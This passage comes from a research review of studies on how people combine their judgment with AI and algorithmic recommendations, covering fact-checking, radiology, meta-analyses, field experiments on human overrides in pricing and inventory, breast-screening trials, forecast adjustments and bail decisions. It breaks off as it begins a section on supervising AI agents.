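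The problem was almost entirely overconfidence. Correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of the 2.2 that perfect reasoning would add. Correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. The participants' answers also showed overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. Someone can overrule the AI without distrusting it if she treats a web page that seems to contradict a claim as proof that the claim is false.

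The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. It assumes that all participants combined the two sources in the same way, so it gives a better idea of the typical mistake than of any one person's.

### Radiologists, AI predictions and clinical histories

People recruited online to check unfamiliar facts have no special expertise, so they may understate what a person can add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

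- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history
- all three

The clinical history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the image, so the history was contextual information. A cloudy patch on an X-ray might be pus or blood, for example, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays.

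Most of the radiologists saw 60 patients once, 15 under each condition. A group of 33 saw the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 diagnosed 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could see how a radiologist's diagnosis of the same patient changed.

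Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists. The main results were much the same when the researchers used several other versions of this standard.

The AI was better at telling sick patients from healthy ones than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's unaided judgment would have been better than 86% of them, so the radiologists had useful information that was missing from the AI's predictions. The clinical history helped the radiologists, as expected, reducing the average gap between their stated probabilities and the specialists' verdicts by 4%.

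The AI's predictions did not reduce that gap. Radiologists' figures moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer per patient, but their diagnoses were no more accurate on average.

This average combines benefit and harm. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. Predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had correctly ruled out a condition more likely to doubt their conclusion. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones.

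The radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. Before starting, they read about its performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Some were randomly assigned to receive bonuses for accuracy, but these made no significant difference.

### Under-weighting and double-counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's stated probability responds to each source. They worked with the logarithm of the odds, which turns combining evidence into addition:

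final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own judgment)

Someone who weighs the evidence perfectly has b = d = 1, if the AI term includes only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own information. The researchers estimated d at 0.88, close to 1, and b at 0.26, far too low.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The right answer is then 80%. With b at 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 and says 59%.

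A radiologist who moves only to 59% gains less from the prediction than they could, but 59% is still closer to the right answer than 50%. Under-weighting alone therefore can't explain why some predictions made diagnoses worse. The radiologists also had to double-count evidence, the mistake that Amin and colleagues modelled. If the AI's prediction rests on a shadow that the radiologist has already allowed for, the right answer stays at 50%, and moving to 59% makes the estimate less accurate.

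The researchers tested this by grouping the assessments by the effect double-counting should have. For about a quarter, the AI should help even a radiologist who double-counts, and the average gap from the specialists' verdict fell by 9.5 percentage points. For 22%, double-counting should push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the gap rose by 4.2 points. For the rest, the AI could either help or hurt, and the gap rose by 3.2 points. A model that included both double-counting and under-weighting also reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions, while a model with only under-weighting predicted an improvement.

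Showing people an uncertain AI assessment did not help in the fact-checking experiment, and it did harm in radiology. The most likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists and their AI examined the same image, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. When the researchers analyzed true and false statements separately, the fact-checkers' unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

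The best way to divide cases between the radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's predictions. If radiologists could combine the evidence perfectly, they should see the predictions much more often.

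This allocation is a calculation from the experimental data, and no hospital has tried it. It considers one condition at a time, although a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew the AI had already taken the easy cases. CheXpert dates from 2019, so the exact split is weak evidence about current systems. The radiologists' behaviour is probably more representative, since their accuracy matched that of the hospital radiologists who originally read the same X-rays.

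### Overconfidence in one study, neglect of the AI in the other

The fact-checking study also reports a simple version of the same model, which makes it possible to compare the two groups.

| Group | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Both groups gave more weight to their own evidence than to the AI's, the fact-checkers by two to one and the radiologists by more than three to one. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight fairly close to 1 but weighted their own evidence much too heavily. The radiologists weighted their own evidence about right but largely discounted the AI.

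Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are open to advice. This is plausible and fits each group's experience. Radiologists have had years to learn how often their diagnoses are correct, while few people have ever tracked how often their fact-checking is right.

But the two studies differ in more than their participants' expertise. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, next to the AI's assessment, so they could learn how far to trust it. The studies also estimated people's private evidence in different ways. And some of the radiologists' reluctance may have been sensible, because a radiologist who knows that the AI has examined the same X-ray might discount its prediction as a rough correction for the overlap in their evidence. This would count as neglect in the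 researchers' model. When the researchers used a version of the model that allows for the overlap, the estimated weight on the AI doubled to 0.53, although that version fitted the radiologists' behaviour less well. Determining whether expertise explains the difference in results would require an experiment that gave experts and amateurs the same task.

The right training depends on the cause. Overconfident people need to see how often their "certain" answers are wrong, and more evidence that the AI is accurate would hardly help them. People who neglect the AI do need that evidence. Neither kind of training would stop double-counting, and neither experiment tested such training.

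### A projection for a newer model

Because GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models, Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the fact-checking results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, with access to web search. They ran Sol on 5,000 of the statements and combined its assessments with the V curve from 2024. The results are a projection, since nobody checked facts with Sol's help. The table compares Sol with GPT-4o on the same statements.

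| Model | Full automation | People decide everything with AI assistance | Best division of cases | Share passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. On the statements they kept, they would be roughly three points more accurate than Sol, whereas they were five points more accurate than GPT-4o. Requiring a human decision would lose much more accuracy with Sol than with GPT-4o. Assisted people are projected to do slightly better than GPT-4o alone but more than three points worse than Sol alone, because they would go on overruling an AI that is right more often.

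The projection assumes that people would treat Sol as they treated GPT-4o. If they trusted Sol more, they would overrule it less often when it was confident, and the loss from human decisions would shrink. But Sol can read the same web pages that people find, so on the statements it is still unsure about, a person's search may find less new information than it did in 2024. Passing those statements to people might then not help at all.

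The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors by hand and found that 12 were due to an incorrect or ambiguous label. So Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, and some of the statements that seem to need a person may have no clear answer.

### How typical the results are

Assisted people often do better than unaided people but worse than the AI, as they did in fact-checking. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons.

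Each result is a value of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The combination of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the combination would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two. The radiologists did unusually badly by comparison, since they did no better with the AI's predictions than without them.

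The baseline is slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, the one that scores higher in a particular experiment has probably been lucky, and the combination is compared with that lucky score. This could explain part of a small average loss, but hardly the much larger losses where the AI was clearly better.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on who was better alone:

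- When the AI was better than people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI.
- When people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above the people.

Vaccaro and colleagues use three tasks from a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues to illustrate when combining people with AI helps. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another, classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems they reviewed, so someone who misjudged the AI's advice could make the result much worse.

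Results also varied by type of task. The combination of person and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks was not, and it rested on only 34 comparisons. A plausible reason for the difference is that creative work can be divided. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

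The average loss may not apply to every way of combining people and AI, because only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. The fact-checking study, which divided whole cases between people and AI and tested the division on new participants, is stronger evidence that dividing the work can outperform both people alone and AI alone.

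Later work has questioned how far the average applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2022–23 studies in the meta-analysis, taken alone, show no overall effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a direct reply to the meta-analysis, reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not.

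It makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. But studies with feedback may differ from studies without it in many other ways, and the reply presents its main comparison as tentative. The fact-checking experiment is a partial counterexample. Participants got feedback on every statement, yet those assisted by the AI did no better than the AI alone, and their accuracy hardly changed as they went along. However, they judged at most 40 statements, on unrelated subjects. Someone who checked claims about one subject for a year would have a better chance of learning where the AI goes wrong.

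The newest and largest review covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and they plan to update the results as new papers appear. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. This review does not support the idea that the losses were disappearing, as the 2022–23 studies may have suggested.

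Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors in the extracted numbers could have affected the estimates. In the new review, the AI was well ahead of people on decision tasks, while the two were about equal on creative ones. Part of the apparent advantage of creative work may therefore come from how evenly matched people and AI are, rather than from the creative work itself.

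In this review, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other respects. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can't show whether the organisation would have done better to automate the task, even if they show that AI helps people.

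## Field experiments on human overrides and human review

People in laboratory experiments usually know they are being studied, and they rarely stand to gain more than a few dollars. A company can run a tougher test by letting its employees override the algorithm as usual, then ignoring the overrides for a random selection of products.

### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments of this kind at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, discounts go through four steps:

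1. A forecasting model predicts how many units of each product would sell in each country at 15 different discounts.
2. A second program picks the discount that should earn the most profit. It has to respect certain limits, such as a maximum change from one week to the next.
3. A category manager, who may look after nothing but men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount.
4. A pricing manager in each country approves or rejects the proposals in batches of up to thousands of products, checking only that the overall level of discounts suits the business.

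The category managers can only lower prices, and only after the algorithm has set them. If they do nothing, the algorithm's price stands. They follow fashion closely and may see a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they propose the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm can charge more where demand is stronger. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices, and sales at those prices made up about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

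The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank managers' overrides by the difference between the profit margin at the manager's price and the margin at the algorithm's price. They included only the bottom half, which were expected to do badly, because blocking those carried less risk for the business. For 15 days, the system discarded the managers' discounts on a random half of the product groups without the managers' knowledge.

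The researchers randomised groups of similar products rather than single ones. If a boot loses its discount while a similar boot keeps one, some shoppers will buy the discounted one instead, which makes the discount's effect look larger than it is.

The second experiment dropped the restriction, so the system blocked every override in the treatment group, good or bad. The experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. The table shows how blocking affected products that had an override.

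| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: bottom half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: bottom half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: top half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the more promising half of the overrides reduced Zalando's profit on those products by about a third, as the last row shows. Stopping managers from changing prices altogether would therefore have been a mistake, even though the first row alone seems to support it.

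The 237% is also less impressive than it looks. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit under the managers' prices, so going from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137 would count as a 237% increase. Half of the products made money at the managers' prices and the other half lost money, so their combined profit was fairly close to zero, which inflates the percentage.

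The second experiment chose its bottom half by the same rule but found a much smaller gain, an estimated 11% with a 95% confidence interval from about −9% to 30%. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, which may be right but does not explain why the estimate is so much lower. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Blocking the overrides left a lot of clothes unsold, and neither experiment ran long enough to show what they would sell for at the end of the season.

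Huelden and colleagues use the limits in step 2 to explain why the company's forecasts could identify overrides that would beat its own algorithm. The algorithm may predict that a deep discount would be profitable but be unable to choose it because the price would change too much in one week. A manager can choose that discount, and if the forecast and the manager agree, breaking the limit is probably safe. But then part of the managers' value comes from having permission that the algorithm lacks, and Zalando might capture some of that value by relaxing the limit whenever the forecast is confident.

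The researchers recommend allowing the promising overrides and blocking the rest. Software would then review people's decisions, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They did not run this as a standing policy. Managers who noticed that certain discounts never took effect might start proposing different ones, and the ranking would then apply to overrides unlike those it was tested on.

### Two experiments with sellers of car parts

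A car parts retailer gave its merchants, the employees who manage its product ranges, a similar power to keep products that software had flagged for removal from particular stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

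As before, people did worse on average but better with some products. Their overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that past sales of a growing part understate future demand. Demand will rise as more cars of a given model reach the age at which the part wears out, and a merchant who knows the car market can anticipate this. The forecasters in the three-way experiment did worst with new products, but their experience could not have told them whether customers would like a new shampoo.

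*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain where an algorithm decided how much stock to hold, using a sales forecast as one input. For some products the algorithm ran alone, and for others merchants could change the forecast before the algorithm used it. The paper calls the second design augmentation, but this report classes it as adjustable automation because people could change only an input. Letting merchants change the forecast raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation.

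The data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products into ten equal groups by gross margin (the previous year's sales multiplied by the margin on each unit). Human changes clearly raised profits only in the top three groups, and the top group alone provided about two-thirds of the total gain. Human changes clearly reduced profits in the two groups between the 20th and 40th percentiles. The chain would have gained slightly more if the merchants had reviewed only the top 30% of products instead of all of them. The chain would need to confirm that cut-off on new data, because the researchers found it by looking at the results.

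The merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The researchers regard margin as a measure of motivation, and the merchants may have thought harder about products that mattered more.

### When a well-informed change still makes a forecast worse

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out how accurate a person's changes have to be before they help. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change, so that the error after the change is ε + η. Its variance is

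var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The merchant's changes always add the second term, because any change makes the forecasts more variable. They improve the forecast only if the third term is negative enough to outweigh the second, which requires

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

To improve an algorithm's forecasts, people's changes must tend to go in the opposite direction to its errors, and they mustn't go too far. Suppose the forecast is ten units too high half the time and ten units too low the other half. A merchant who always knows which way it is wrong, but corrects it by 25 units, makes the forecasts worse, because they are off by 15 units every time instead of ten.

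The merchants in the experiment passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance of −2,065 counts twice and so removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. Almost none of the improvement came from correcting a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, so the merchants must have known something about individual products.

However, better forecasts and higher profits did not always go together. Merchants raised profits more on parts from large suppliers than on those from small suppliers, although their changes made no detectable difference to forecast accuracy for the large suppliers. A forecast that is ten units out costs much more on a part with a high margin than on one with a low margin, and running out of stock may cost more than having some left over. A firm that grades its forecasters on accuracy alone could therefore stop them from making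 changes that raise profits.

The two experiments differed in whether people changed an input or a finished decision, but also in the decision at stake, which was whether to keep a product in one and how much of it to stock in the other. They therefore do not establish that people should change inputs and leave finished decisions alone, though that conclusion would fit the idea that an algorithm can make better use of a specific fact than of a complete rival answer. A direct test would let merchants change the input for some products and the final stock level for others.

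### Advice that workers could ignore

Vending-machine workers make the final decision about what to stock because they fill the machines. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2019; final version published in 2021), Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that chose which drinks each machine should stock every week, then used the sales to update its estimates for the next week. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations.

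At a company operating around Tokyo it did not, because on average the workers didn't follow the advice. Kawaguchi also tested whether workers would be more willing to follow advice that took their own sales forecasts into account. They were slightly more willing, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023).

This effect is modest compared with the laboratory experiments, in which many people chose to use a model when they were allowed to make even tiny changes. One reason may be that following the model in a laboratory takes no work. The vending-machine workers already had a financial incentive to increase sales, but according to an earlier HKUST (2022) summary, they gave the extra workload as their main reason for ignoring the advice. A worker can trust the algorithm completely and still prefer to bring the same crates as last week because changing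 them takes more work.

Kawaguchi also compared workers and vending machines without randomising them, which gives weaker evidence. Workers who were used to more discretion followed the algorithm less, but including their forecasts in it increased their use of its advice more than it did for other workers. When workers did adopt its suggestions, they avoided doing so on the busiest machines, where a bad choice of drinks would have lost the most sales. This limits how much revenue the algorithm can add, even if its advice is good.

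In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modeled how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer set prices. They then showed each salesperson the price from their own model while they were preparing a quote, and profits rose. The model lacked the salesperson's knowledge of the particular customer, but it applied the salesperson's pricing policy more consistently than the salesperson did.

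### A banker between the AI and the customer

An override can also affect people outside the organisation, who may respond differently to advice if they know that a person was involved. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They first measured the quality of the advice, and then whether customers followed it.

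The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans. It used seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and its predictions of whether a borrower would default were right 73% of the time. In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24, using the same seven facts. They then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise their answers. This is AI assistance, with the banker making the final recommendation. To reward accuracy, Yang and colleagues picked two recommendations at random and paid the bankers €10 for each one that was right.

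The bankers moved towards the AI's recommendations but still disagreed with it on 30% of their final ones. Their advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping a banker in the process did not reduce quality. With only 27 bankers, though, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points in accuracy to a gain of about two. The bankers had no contextual information about the borrowers, so there was little reason to expect them to outperform the AI.

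The second stage was the randomised experiment. At two branches, 130 customers received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before receiving advice and once after. A lottery determined who would be paid for one of their decisions. The customers were told one of three things about where the advice came from:

- an AI system
- a banker working with an AI system
- a banker, with no mention that the banker had used AI

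The second and third groups saw the same advice, which was the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan. The AI's recommendations differed from the bankers' on two of the ten loans, but each set was right on seven.

Customers followed the bankers' advice more often than the AI's. On the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave exactly the same advice, 79% of final decisions matched it when customers knew that a banker was involved, compared with 68% when they thought the advice came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and nine for the safer ones, though the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

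Customers who thought they were dealing with a banker alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so they probably weren't responding to the idea that a banker and an AI make a strong team. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues told everyone that the advice was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. People still followed it somewhat more when a banker was involved. The researchers attribute this mainly to emotional trust, meaning people feel more comfortable relying on a person when they are unsure.

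Following the advice raised payoffs because the advice was fairly good. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher with a banker than with AI alone, but this doesn't mean that customers ended up with 45% more euros, because the estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives enormous weight to the difference between losing everything and keeping €100. If a bad loan lost the whole €100, avoiding a bad loan in eight of every 100 decisions would produce the entire effect and would be worth an average of about €8 per decision.

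The researchers acknowledge that the extra trust would have cost customers money if the advice had been poor. The trust also creates an awkward incentive, because although the bankers in this study had the final say, a bank might win the same trust with a banker who approved every recommendation without reading it.

In child protection, an algorithm was added to decisions that people already made. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether social workers saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had access to the score. The workers did not get this result by simply investigating the children with the highest scores, so measuring only how often they agreed with the algorithm might have made the tool look like a failure.

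### Removing a second reader from breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Most of these women are healthy, so the second reading takes up a great deal of specialist time and seldom finds a cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need it. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard double reading or to the following process:

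1. The AI gives the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. If the score is between 1 and 9, one radiologist reads the scan. If it is 10, two radiologists do.
3. The radiologists can see the score, and on higher-risk scans the AI also marks the places that look suspicious.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back.

The AI decides how many people look at a scan, but at least one person looks at every scan. This makes the process a form of triage, unlike the selective automation that Raghu and colleagues proposed for eye photographs.

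Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new process reduced the number of readings by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The share of women called back unnecessarily hardly changed, at 1.5% under the new process and 1.4% under double reading.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. These include the cancers that the readers missed. In the final results, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

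That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new process was no more than 20% worse, and it passed that test. The result supports the claim that a single reader with AI is about as safe as two readers without it, but it doesn't establish that the AI process prevents interval cancers. The trial changed both the number of readers and the information on their screens, so it can't show how much each contributed.

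*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which was much larger, with about 463,000 women, but did not randomise them. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. It labelled scans that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist was about to clear a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Two radiologists still read every scan.

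In PRAIM, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but radiologists could choose when to use the tool and may have used it for scans that differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. The similarity to the MASAI result is reassuring about cancer detection in everyday practice, but it is weaker evidence on removing a reader, because PRAIM kept both readers.

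### Why the results differ

People worked on very different sets of cases in these experiments. Zalando's category managers picked out about 7% of prices, while the merchants at the spare-parts chain changed most of the forecasts they saw. An average effect of "human overrides" mixes the cases that people chose well with those they should have left alone, and an experiment that covers only one kind will seem to show that overrides help in general, or that they hurt. MASAI avoids much of this problem by assigning the second reader to the scans most likely to show cancer.

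What people knew matters at least as much. A merchant may know which cars are getting old, and a fashion specialist may know which boots are going out of style. The bankers had the same seven facts as the AI and no way to learn more about a borrower. When they disagreed with it, they were mostly interpreting the same evidence differently, and the advice did not improve. Letting the bankers phone the borrowers might have changed the result of the first stage without changing how customers reacted.

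Which arrangement looks better can depend on the outcome measured, even when the cases and the people are identical. Over two weeks in the first Zalando experiment, blocking the managers' discounts cut revenue by 60% but raised profit, so whether the block looks like a success depends on which of the two is measured. At the bank, advice was no more accurate with a human adviser, so the case for having one rests almost entirely on whether customers acted on the advice. In breast screening, the AI process looks clearly better than double reading when judged by the number of cancers detected, but the number of interval cancers shows only that it is unlikely to be much worse.

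## Records of how people use their control in deployed systems

Zalando could measure what its managers' discounts were worth because it discarded some of them at random. Few organisations do this, and most have only a log of what the algorithm proposed, what people changed and what happened afterwards.

A log records how often people intervene, on which cases, and how those cases turned out. For some decisions, it also shows what would have happened without the intervention. If a planner raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,200 and customers order 1,150, the change reduced the error from 150 to 50. But if a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. And if a programmer stops an AI agent before it runs a command, the log can't show what the command would have done.

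People also choose where to intervene. If doctors mostly override an algorithm on their sickest patients, those patients will probably do worse than the rest, and overrides will look harmful even if every one of them helped.

### Planners who adjust company forecasts

Forecasting is the easiest case to study, because the records contain both the algorithm's forecast and the person's. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer system produced each initial forecast, and the companies' planners could adjust it, officially to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the four companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

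Planners' larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a sign of general optimism.

The size of a change probably matters because it reflects the planner's reasons for making it. A planner who cuts a forecast by 40% is likely to know something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled an order. Someone who moves it from 1,000 to 1,020 may just be tinkering, and has little to gain even if the direction is right. A company might do better if it ignored very small changes, as long as planners didn't exaggerate them to get past the limit. Telling planners to make bigger changes would not help, because it would give them no new information.

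Optimism may not fully explain the upward changes. If running out of stock costs more than having some left over, a planner may deliberately forecast too high. That is bad forecasting but may be sensible stock control, and researchers can't distinguish it from optimism using only a log of forecast errors.

A company that studies its own log also has to check whether it recorded sales or orders as demand. Suppose customers want 120 units, the system forecasts 110, and a planner cuts the forecast to 90. The company stocks 90 units and sells them all. If it records sales, the planner's forecast looks perfect and the system's looks 20 units too high, although the system's was closer to what customers wanted.

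The planners may also have had a fairly weak system to improve on. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same subject, describes the usual company method as a simple statistical one that uses only the series' past values. A planner who knows about a promotion can easily improve such a forecast. The algorithm in the retail experiment already had the scheduled promotions, so forecasters there had to know something less obvious to improve on it.

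### Judges who override bail recommendations

Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk of misconduct, such as failing to appear in court, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision, so this is a form of AI assistance.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

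Only released defendants have a chance to misbehave, so the log can't show how risky the detained ones were. The researchers addressed this problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases but release different shares of defendants.

In an invented example, three judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants with the same risk score. The strictest judge releases 60, and 12% of those misbehave. Another releases 80, with a rate of 14%, and the most lenient releases 90, with a rate of 15%. The rate rises by one percentage point for every ten extra releases, so it would be about 16% if a judge released everyone.

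The strictest judge released 60 defendants, including about seven of the 16 who would misbehave. The other nine must be among the 40 she detained, a rate of 22%. If she had chosen at random, the rate would have been 16% in both groups, so she can see differences between people whom the algorithm scores the same.

With estimates for whole groups, the researchers can also work out how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as a given judge. Beating the algorithm is harder than beating chance. Suppose people with high scores misbehave 30% of the time and those with low scores 10%. A judge who releases a high scorer and detains a low scorer has to make up that 20-point difference by finding an unusually safe person among the high scorers, an unusually risky one among the low scorers, or both.

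When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

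A court would need to check judges' performance on new cases before letting only the best tenth override the algorithm, because some judges will reach the top of any ranking by luck. The estimates are also least certain for defendants whom almost every judge detains, because the researchers have to extrapolate furthest for them. Misconduct is only one consideration. A judge may release someone with a high score because that person would lose a job after a month in jail, and a comparison of misconduct rates would measure only the risk of the release.

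How often judges agree with an algorithm is a poor guide to its value. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge may get less of the blame for a crime committed by a released defendant if the algorithm had also recommended release.

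Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges were probably thinking about the voters, but a court that looked only at the log might conclude that they had briefly come to trust the algorithm.

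### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent makes many small decisions during one task. To fix a fault in a website, for instance, it may read 20 files, run some tests, rewrite the code and publish the result. People could intervene at any of these steps or at none.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user:

- An operator plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
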